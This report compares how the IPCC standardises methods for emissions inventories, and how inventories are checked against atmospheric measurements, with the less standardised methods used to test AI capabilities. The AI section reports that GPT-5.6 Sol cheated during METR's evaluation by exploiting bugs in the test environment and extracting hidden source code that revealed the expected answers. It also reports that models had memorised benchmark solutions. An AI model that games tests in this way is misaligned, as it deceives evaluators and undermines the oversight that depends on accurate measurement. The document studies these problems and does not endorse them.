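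The Panel also agreed to hold an expert meeting on alkalinity enhancement and direct ocean capture. The Task Force and the three working groups will organise it jointly, which gives the opponents the environmental expertise they had asked for. The supporters got a provision for updates and additions to the report, "as needed", during the IPCC's eighth assessment cycle. The Panel plans to finish the seventh cycle by late 2029, so a method for the open sea is unlikely to appear before the 2030s.

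The phrase "already processed" seems to exclude a plant built only to pump in seawater and strip out its carbon dioxide. A desalination plant that added the equipment to its existing flow would qualify. Such a plant would disturb the sea less because it takes in the water anyway. Its operators also know how much water it handles.

The restriction leaves the main measurement problem unsolved. After a desalination plant discharges its treated water, the water still has to absorb carbon dioxide from the air, and nobody can meter that absorption any better than they can for a purpose-built plant. Under the instructions attached to the decision, authors must provide factors for the "consequential removal of CO2 from the atmosphere", so they will have to work on how to estimate this absorption, the same problem that made open water difficult.

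Enhanced weathering has a similar problem, because rain washes some of the dissolved carbon from treated fields into rivers and eventually the sea. It stayed in the outline, which suggests that doubts about measurement alone were not enough to exclude a technology. Concern about harm to the sea probably explains why ocean removal was treated differently, though the experts were also more confident that they could verify weathering by testing soil and water.

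### Control before anyone writes

Governments had more power over the report at this stage than in Kyoto in 2019, when the text was already written and the Panel accepted the oil and gas methods despite Saudi Arabia's objection. In Lima they were still deciding the outline, and a chapter needed consensus to be included, so disagreement was enough to keep a method out of the 2027 report.

Saudi Arabia could have used the same power to refuse any outline without the ocean chapters. But that would have delayed the methods for direct air capture and carbon storage too, and the Panel had promised the report by the end of 2027. The deadline probably helped the side content with a shorter report.

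The outline also binds the authors, who under the decision may provide new guidance only for the chapters it lists, apart from changes needed to keep other chapters consistent. They should avoid, as far as possible, working on subjects that would end up in an appendix. An author who thinks in 2026 that alkalinity enhancement is ready cannot add a chapter on it, however good the evidence.

Governments can reasonably decide what they want a report to cover, and stopping early saves specialists from spending two years on a method that nobody will use. But governments had to judge whether a method was possible without seeing anyone try to write one. The reasons for their decision are also harder to trace than they would be in written reviews of a draft, because the delegates worked out the Lima compromise in a contact group.

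The decision does not forbid countries from reporting ocean removal. The IPCC says the Guidelines have a category called "other", where a country can enter a removal for which no method exists, though this reading was debated in Copenhagen. A government that used the category would have to devise and defend its own calculation. Dropping Volume 7 could leave the first claims of ocean removal with less shared guidance than any other part of an inventory.

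### Soot and other short-lived substances

The IPCC is also preparing a methodology report on *short-lived climate forcers*, substances that warm or cool the climate but stay in the air for a relatively short time. They include black carbon, the main component of soot, and sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. Neither is among the seven gases or groups of gases that the Paris rules require countries to include in their national totals.

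The Panel decided in 2019 to write this report and agreed on its outline in July 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. So governments are willing to let experts develop methods for substances that the treaty does not require countries to count. Measuring soot does not change a country's total under the Paris rules, but reporting ocean removal might lower it. That may be one reason governments found ocean removal harder to agree on. Another may be that deploying ocean removal could cause damage, whereas measuring soot involves no deployment.

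### Since Lima

The carbon removal report now has authors, who first met in Rome in April 2026. Under the IPCC workplan, experts review the first draft in the second half of this year. Governments and experts review the second draft in mid-2027, and the Panel considers the final text later that year.

The expert meeting on the ocean was less certain, because the Lima decision set no date or budget for it. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told delegates that someone would first have to bring a proposal to the Panel's next session, scheduled for Bangkok in March 2026.

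Even the chapters that survived will bind nobody unless the parties to the Paris Agreement also agree to their use.

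## Checking reported emissions against the atmosphere

Countries that use the same method produce comparable figures, but those figures can all be wrong in the same way. If the Refinement's higher methane factor for non-dairy cattle in Africa is more accurate than the 2006 default, every country that used the default reported about 40% too little methane from those animals, and reviewers had no reason to object.

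A shared method can also hide differences between countries. Suppose two countries produce the same amount of natural gas, but one loses 1% of it through leaks and the other 4%. If both apply a default of 2%, they report identical emissions. Scientists can independently test some of these figures by measuring the gases in the air.

### From concentrations to emissions

An *atmospheric inversion* estimates emissions of a gas from its concentration in the air. Instruments on tall masts record the concentration many times a day. Clean air from the ocean gives the background level, and anything above that comes from sources upwind. A model of the wind calculates how much a tonne emitted in each place would raise the concentration at each mast.

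Most inversions also need a *prior*, an initial map of emissions, which is often the national inventory spread over a grid. A program predicts concentrations from this map and adjusts the map until the predictions fit the measurements as well as the uncertainties allow.

In the simplest case, with one country and one mast, the calculation is a weighted average:

Corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate from the air − prior)

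w = P² / (P² + M²)

P is the uncertainty of the prior, and M is the uncertainty of the estimate from the air, including errors in the wind model. Suppose the inventory gives 200,000 tonnes of methane, which should raise the concentration at the mast by 20 parts per billion. But the instruments record a rise of 25, so the estimate from the air alone is 250,000 tonnes.

*Illustration: the same reading with good and poor measurements, in thousands of tonnes of methane*

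| | Good measurements | Poor measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, from the inventory | 200 ± 40 | 200 ± 40 |
| Estimate from the air | 250 ± 30 | 250 ± 80 |
| Weight w | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Corrected estimate | 232 ± 24 | 210 ± 36 |

In the second column, the result stays close to the inventory because the measurements are too weak to change it much. Agreement between an inversion and an inventory is therefore little evidence that the inventory is accurate if there are only a few measurement masts.

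The method also suits some gases much better than others, according to Maksyutov, Eggleston and colleagues (2019) in *Quality Assurance/Quality Control and Verification*, a chapter of the 2019 Refinement. It suits fluorinated gases best, because they have virtually no natural sources and their inventories are uncertain. Methane gives a strong signal, though wetlands emit it too. For carbon dioxide from fuel, the inventory is usually more accurate than the inversion. Carbon dioxide from forests and soils is harder still to check, because an inversion cannot separate natural from human causes any better than a forest survey can.

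### American gas leaks

In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues compared measurements at US oil and gas sites with estimates from the air. The two agreed, and the team estimated that methane emissions equaled 2.3% of US gas production, according to *Atmospheric observations suggest methane emissions in north-eastern China growing*, a later study that used the figure.

A later inversion, *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities*, covered the United States, Canada and Mexico. It estimated that US oil and gas emissions averaged 14.8 million tonnes of methane a year, with a range of 12.4 to 16.5 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate for the same years was 8.7 million. The difference is equivalent to about 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the Paris rules, which count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The paper's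 estimates for Canada and Mexico were 67% and 50% above their national reports. The error also varied within countries. The inventories did not underestimate emissions from the Marcellus gas field in the United States or from Mexico's main offshore oil field.

The error seems to come mainly from the emission factors. Compilers often count valves, hatches and other components, then multiply each count by an average leak rate. *Methane emissions from upstream oil and gas production in Canada are underestimated* describes how this approach tends to miss rare large emitters. These "super-emitters" are often sites where something has gone wrong, according to *Declining methane emissions and steady, high leakage rates observed over multiple years*, a study of a field in the western United States.

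Suppose that 990 of a country's 1,000 gas sites each leak 1 tonne a year and the other ten each leak 300. The total is 3,990 tonnes. A team that tests 50 sites at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten large leaks. It would then estimate a total of 1,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the true figure, even if nobody lied.

### HFC-23 and the missing reductions

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a hundred years, a tonne of it traps about 14,700 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. China reported that it had prevented 45% of the HFC-23 emissions from this process in 2015 and 99.8% in 2018, and India ordered its factories to destroy all their HFC-23. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between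 2014 and 2017, but measurements of the air showed that emissions had increased.

Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to later years in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. They used five remote stations to estimate global emissions, and one at Gosan in South Korea to estimate emissions from eastern China. They estimated 15,500 tonnes worldwide for 2021, compared with 2,800 in official reports. Eastern China alone emitted 3,500 tonnes more that year than China reported for the whole country, and 4,300 tonnes more in 2022.

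Reported emissions depend heavily on the share of the gas that factories destroy. A factory that generates 1,000 tonnes and destroys 99.8% emits 2 tonnes, but if it really destroys only 90%, it emits 100 tonnes. Adam and colleagues think factories probably destroy less than governments report. They also estimated emissions from other sources, such as fluoropolymer manufacturing. Even when they used the highest published emission factors and allowed for some HFC-23 forming in the air, the total for 2021 reached only 4,600 tonnes.

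These factors could be far too low, or a source could be missing, so the evidence does not prove false reporting. It is also weak evidence about IPCC methods, since China sent these figures to the UN Environment Programme under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. About two-thirds of the global gap lies outside eastern China, and the monitoring network is too sparse to locate most of it. India reported zero emissions in 2021 and 2022, and no station was close enough to check.

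### Chinese coal

For carbon dioxide from fuel, researchers usually learn more by testing the fuel than by testing the air. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) noted in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* that existing inventories of China's 2008 emissions differed by 15%. They revised the figures for energy use and cement production and used new measurements of Chinese coal, which contained less carbon per tonne than the IPCC default implied. Their total for 2000 to 2013 was 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon (about 10.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) below earlier estimates.

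On this account, the main error was in the default factor, with some error in the activity data. But Teng and Zhu (2015) argued in *谁的估计更准确？* ("Whose estimate is more accurate?") that the study contained calculation and comparison errors and had not shown that China's national inventory was too high. Teng worked at Tsinghua University and Zhu at a research institute under China's state planning commission.

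Comparisons of coal are easy to get wrong because carbon content can be given per tonne of coal or per unit of energy. For example, one coal might contain 0.67 tonnes of carbon and give 26 gigajoules of heat per tonne, while a poorer one contains 0.52 tonnes and gives 20. The poorer coal has 22% less carbon per tonne but almost the same amount per gigajoule. A compiler who starts from energy statistics will therefore see almost no difference in carbon content between the two.

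### Satellites over China

In 2019 Maksyutov and colleagues still described estimating human-caused emissions from satellite data as experimental. Satellites are now the main source of measurements for some countries. China had fewer than ten ground stations measuring methane in 2025, while satellites make thousands to millions of observations over the country each year.

*Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from the TROPOMI satellite instrument for 2019 to 2024. It focused on eastern and central China, which accounts for about 93% of the country's emissions, because the satellite data for the west were less reliable. It estimated human-caused emissions at 47.4 million tonnes of methane a year (range 45.6 to 49.8 million). This was 13% below the inventories used for comparison, which came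 from researchers rather than from China's official report.

The 2025 edition of one of these research inventories, the European Commission's EDGAR, puts China's methane emissions 15.9 million tonnes a year lower than an earlier edition did, mainly because of better methods for fossil fuels, rice and wastewater. Earlier inversions had suggested a smaller correction of 7 to 12 million tonnes.

The most useful result is for coal mines, where output rose by 4.1% a year but methane emissions rose by only 0.8%, so emissions per tonne of coal fell. Over five years, an inventory with a fixed factor per tonne would show an increase of about 22%, against roughly 4% in the inversion. Huang and colleagues suggest that production moved towards mines that release less methane and that new subsidies encouraged operators to capture it. An inventory compiler could account for both changes by updating the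 emission factor, but would need data on the mines to do so.

The inversions disagree with each other, though. For methane from all sources in the same region, Huang and colleagues estimated 50.7 to 55.9 million tonnes a year, while one global inversion gave 58.3 to 68.1 million and another gave 47 to 48.3 million. These ranges do not overlap, so a government could dispute one satellite estimate by citing another.

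### The British and Swiss checks

The United Kingdom and Switzerland compare their emissions inventories with atmospheric measurements every year and publish the results in their reports to the UNFCCC. The British government has supported measurements at Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, since 1987. The site receives clean air from the Atlantic when the wind is westerly and polluted air from Europe when the wind changes direction. The government later added three tall masts in Britain. *UK greenhouse gas emissions monitoring and verification*, a page from BEIS, the business ministry at the time, dates this expansion to 2011.

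The Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs the inversion to find the map of emissions that best reproduces the measurements. It then adds up the emissions within the country and compares the total with the inventory, as its *UK Greenhouse Gas Emission Verification System* explains. For methane, the version that Maksyutov and colleagues describe used no prior estimate of emissions, so the inventory could not influence the result. The inversion and the inventory agreed for 2013 to 2015, when all the stations were working. They differed more in earlier years, when the team relied on Mace Head and one Dutch mast. The annex in Ricardo's *UK NID 2025*, the country's inventory document, covers ten hydrofluorocarbons separately.

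One of these, HFC-134a, led to a correction. It is the main coolant in car air conditioning, and the inversion suggested that the inventory overestimated its emissions. *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations*, by Say, Manning and colleagues, examined the discrepancy. The inventory's compilers found several doubtful assumptions in their model of cooling equipment, and revising them brought the two estimates closer together. The activity was real and nobody had hidden anything, but the compilers had assumed emission rates that were too high.

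Switzerland used four stations to estimate its methane emissions at 196,000 tonnes, give or take 18,000. The inventory gave 206,000, give or take 33,000, so the difference is well within the uncertainty. The Swiss inversion used the inventory as its prior, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. But by the simple formula above, reducing the uncertainty from 33,000 to 18,000 tonnes implies a weight of about 0.7 on the measurements, so the estimate probably depends more on them than on the inventory.

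Australia goes further for sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment. Its compilers adjust the leakage rate in the inventory each year to match measurements at Cape Grim in Tasmania. This should make the figure more accurate, but it means those measurements can't be used as an independent check on it.

The practice is spreading slowly. Ireland's 2026 submission includes the Environmental Protection Agency's *Comparison of national emissions inventory with inverse estimates from atmospheric observations* (2026). An EU research project paid for the comparison, and scientists from the University of Bristol, the Met Office and the Swiss laboratory Empa led it, so Ireland still depended on a few specialists abroad.

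### Why the comparison is voluntary

The IPCC guidance encourages such comparisons but describes them as "not established as a standard tool" for inventory compilers. Maksyutov and colleagues set three conditions for relying on one: modellers have validated the inversion, there are enough measurements to outweigh the inversion's prior emissions estimate, and the inventory is not already more certain than the inversion. If the two estimates still differ, both teams should look for the cause. The compilers should first check that both figures cover the same area, period and sources, then recheck the activity data and emission factors where the gap is largest.

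Few countries can meet these conditions. The work requires expensive instruments and specialist modellers, and it usually takes longer than the annual inventory cycle. The British estimates lag by two years (Gardiner 2023, *Progress towards operational GHG inventory verification system in the UK*). The work is also harder for a small country in the middle of a continent, where wind carries in neighbours' emissions, than for Britain or Australia, which are surrounded by sea. The guidance suggests that such inland countries work together or take their figures from global inversions, but those can differ widely, as the results for China show.

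A compulsory check would therefore apply unevenly, because it would cover countries near good stations but miss those without any, such as India in the HFC-23 case. The guidance is also part of the 2019 Refinement, which is voluntary.

The IPCC Guidelines require one cross-check, according to the GHG Management Institute, which trains inventory compilers. Countries must calculate carbon dioxide from fossil fuels twice, once from the fuel supplied to the whole economy and once from the fuel burned in each sector. This catches omissions and arithmetic errors, but both totals may depend on the same national energy statistics, so they can agree even when those statistics are wrong.

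### What only an inventory can do

Even much more accurate inversions could not replace inventories. Suppose satellite data show that a district with a coal mine, a landfill, a gas network and 200,000 cattle emits 50,000 tonnes more methane than its government reported. The government needs to know which sources to regulate, but it cannot work that out from the methane concentration alone. Chemical tracers can help, since fossil and biological carbon have different isotope ratios, but modellers otherwise divide the excess mainly according to the prior map, which comes from an inventory.

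Inventories also count petrol where it is sold, even if it is burned elsewhere, and leave international shipping and aviation fuel out of national totals. Atmospheric measurements do not reflect these accounting rules, so even a perfect inversion would differ from a perfect inventory unless someone first adjusted for them.

Inventories also cover years before the measurements began. In January 2026 the British government announced new methods that would lower its 1990 estimate by about 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and raise its 2023 estimate by less than 1 million, according to *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics* (2026). These changes would reduce the country's reported fall in emissions since 1990 by roughly one percentage point.

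Nearly all of the change for 1990 comes from landfill and shipping. Britain has no data on landfilled waste before 1997, so compilers had estimated it from household and employment statistics. An external review found this inconsistent with the IPCC Guidelines, and the compilers now use economic output instead. Years earlier, they had listed their landfill assumptions for review after their methane estimates for the early years differed from those based on atmospheric measurements.

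Because the method was public, an outsider could find that fault and the compilers could correct the whole series from 1990. An agreed method lets anyone see how a country arrived at a figure, trace it to a source and territory, and recalculate it. The figure can still be wrong if the default factor doesn't suit the country, the list of sources is incomplete, or a factory didn't destroy the gas it claimed to destroy. Treaty bodies could keep inventories and reduce this weakness by requiring governments to publish any credible atmospheric estimate beside their own and explain the difference.

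## AI capability measurement: who writes the methods now, and how far results depend on them

Countries report their emissions using largely the same public method, but the companies and institutes that test AI models mostly choose their own. In 2026, the choice of method sometimes changed a result severalfold.

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Lawmakers could use them to set a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a legal duty begins.

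### From a task to a claim about ability

Evaluators first decide which ability to measure, then choose tasks that require it. To measure skill at breaking into computers, for example, they may use puzzles in which the model must get past the defences of a small system and find a hidden string of text. A set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring is called a *benchmark*.

A language model only produces text, so during a test it needs a *harness*, software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output to the model. The harness also sets which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still read, and how many attempts it gets. A model that uses tools over many steps is called an *agent*.

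The next step is *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to bring out the model's full ability. They may reword the instructions, ask for step-by-step reasoning or allow more computing time. They risk tailoring the instructions to the particular questions, as a teacher who had seen the exam might tailor lessons to it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, therefore recommends splitting the questions. Out of 100, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 72 to adjust the instructions and 25 for the reported score.

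For scoring, a program can compare the answer with a known one, or a person or another AI model can grade it. Evaluators also have to decide how to combine several attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its average score is 20%, but if one success in ten attempts is enough, the score is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

Both figures are correct. The first is more useful to a customer who needs reliable work, and the second to someone worried about a hacker who can easily try ten times.

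The last step is to infer an ability from the score. If a model solves half of 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, so its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. That range accounts only for chance in which tasks the evaluators picked. We can't tell from it whether a model that does well on puzzles could also break into a company's defended network.

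### Three answers for one model

METR, an American non-profit that tests leading models, sums up a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR tests the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half.

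In June, METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how those attempts were scored. The second column of the table illustrates this with an invented case in which a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

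| Cheating counts as | Successes in the invented case | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (discarded) | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the invented example, the time horizon is shorter than 20 hours if the success rate on 20-hour tasks is below 50%, exactly 20 hours if the rate is 50%, and longer if it is above 50%.

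Each way of scoring cheating is defensible. METR usually counts it as failure, but a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding a fault in the test, which seems wrong for a test of programming but less so for a test of hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so that rule is less neutral than it sounds. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

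If a legal duty began at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it could not settle whether the model had crossed a threshold written as a number of hours.

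Stricter instructions might reduce the problem, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. But evaluators would then have to agree on those instructions as well as the rest of the method.

### What the model is allowed to remember

The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score measures the player's efficiency against a human baseline, not only the number of games won. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

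*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), by two OpenAI employees, describes how the benchmark's official harness treated GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

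OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and it recommended that others use its settings when they compare models. But anyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment, and the gap was even larger for the next model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses, as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

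*GPT-6 Astra's score on the same games, by the amount of reasoning allowed*

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes scores greatly with the first harness and hardly at all with the second, so no fixed factor converts a score from one harness to the other. The second harness's score is 1.6 times the first's at maximum effort and 5.6 times at low effort.

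ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Someone choosing between two models may prefer the Standard results, while a regulator worried about what a determined user could do with a model would need something closer to the Provider Adapter results. The drawback of the Provider Adapter is that each company supplies its own features, and ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves.

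Reporting both scores did not prevent confusion. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so its score was about eight times Sol's, not nearly thirteen times.

### Tests that reject correct answers

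The tasks can also be bad even when an evaluator has chosen a sensible harness and scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming after OpenAI released it in 2024. It gives a model real problems from public software projects to fix. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the fix has to pass all of them. OpenAI had tried to make sure the problems were fair by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates before it chose 500.

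OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it was withdrawing its support for the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

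A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement came from faults in the test. The auditors checked only problems that a model tended to fail, so they would have missed most of the ones that were too easy.

The auditors also found *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data had included test problems or their solutions. All the leading models they checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included information about a later release of the software, which contained the parameter the hidden tests required.

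Publishing a test question can make it useless, but if evaluators keep their questions private, outsiders cannot check them for faults. Emissions inventories do not have this problem, because cattle emit the same amount of methane whether or not the IPCC publishes an emission factor for them.

OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but within months it withdrew that advice too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit combining AI agents with human review classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while experienced engineers put the figure at 249. The share of tasks that leading models solved had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

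Those figures imply that the faults raised scores as well as lowering them. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks passes about 587, including at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise one model's score and lower another's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

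The audits seem careful, and OpenAI published its reasons. But in both cases a company that competes on these benchmarks decided which ones still deserved attention, and nobody else was responsible for checking the benchmarks before the industry relied on them.

### Who writes the tests

| Body | Main work | Does it write test methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build models, test them and set their own thresholds | Yes, mostly for their own use |
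| Independent testers, such as METR and ARC Prize | Build benchmarks and test models | Yes |
| National institutes | Test models, build testing software and advise governments | Yes, as guidance |
| The institutes' network, NAAIMES | Runs joint tests and agrees on good practice | Yes, as guidance |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research for governments | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarises research for governments | No |

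Developers have most of the practical power over how AI capabilities are measured. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the three GPT-5.6 models at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI built the models, wrote the thresholds and decided whether the models had reached them, roughly as if a government wrote its own inventory method, set its own emissions limit and reviewed its own report.

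Outside testers provide some check, but they depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers against treating the test as formal oversight. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.

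Several governments have set up their own institutes to test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the best known. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI has written a draft guide to automated benchmark tests and released it for public comment. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it helps to enforce the EU's AI Act as well, so its methods are more closely tied to legal duties. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to NAAIMES. An evaluator could meet that requirement with many different harnesses.

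The institutes began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator, according to the British technology ministry (DSIT, 2025). China is not a member, although Chinese companies make some of the leading models.

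After a meeting in San Diego that month, the members listed eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their choices well enough for others to repeat the test, and give the uncertainty of each result. They did not agree on how flexible a standard reporting template should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, or how much evaluators should publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

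The network completed its first guide in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on the American draft. To keep results comparable, it says evaluators should always score outputs the same way, but they may vary prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best.

The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests, and nobody has to follow it. It largely leaves agent tests to other publications, although METR's time horizon and both of ARC Prize's scores come from testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

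### When institutes tested the same model

The network's joint exercises are AI testing's closest equivalent to having several compilers prepare an emissions inventory for the same country. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They used school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

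| Institute | Maths problems, % correct | Reading test, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, but their first results still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the limits on how much the model could write and to how each program extracted the final answer. A program marks correct work as wrong if it cuts the model off before the final answer or extracts the wrong part of the text.

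The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time writing precise instructions, while the other two gave it only basic ones. Singapore also showed it four examples, while Britain showed it none. Nobody had made an error, so debugging could not close the gap, and the institutes could only report the range of scores and explain how each was produced.

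An agreed method has to deal with both kinds of disagreement. Experts can settle the first by finding the bug. The second, over how much elicitation to use, is more like choosing a time horizon for methane, because the right amount depends on what the measurement is for.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network presented its third exercise, the first on agents, that July. The United States is not listed as a participant in either, though the third used a version of one benchmark that CAISI had prepared.

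One part of the third exercise measured hacking skills. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two openly available models on two benchmarks, starting with the same settings and then changing one at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's role. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and identifies the models only as E and F.

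Most changes made little difference to the success rate. The models solved almost no extra tasks when the limit on how much text they could process was doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). Removing one of the main tools lowered the scores somewhat, but the models usually worked around its absence, for example by running Python commands through another program. These results are evidence that not every setting matters as much as the ARC Prize harness did, but they come from only two models, neither of which solved many of the harder tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit might hold back a more capable model.

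The choice of benchmark mattered far more. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 67% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 10% on the other. A rule that referred only to "performance on a hacking test" would therefore mean very little.

The exercise also turned up faulty tasks. One prompt directed the model to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, though some of those tasks were still solvable.

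Even the report on the exercise contains an error of this kind. *Temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, was one setting that did matter. The statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected. The report's conclusions swap the two models, and UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the reversal. A public review, like the one the IPCC holds for its drafts, might well have caught the error.

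### Panels that assess the evidence

Two international bodies now assess research on AI for governments, and people sometimes compare them to the IPCC. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises what is known about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI without recommending policies.

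The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

Neither body's mandate includes writing test methods, so neither can now issue a standard harness or a rule on cheating. Both resemble the IPCC working groups that assess climate science. The nearest equivalent of the inventory Task Force is the institutes' network. To copy the IPCC arrangement for AI, a proposal would have to add a treaty that refers to the network's guidance and a body of governments with the job of making it binding, neither of which exists now.

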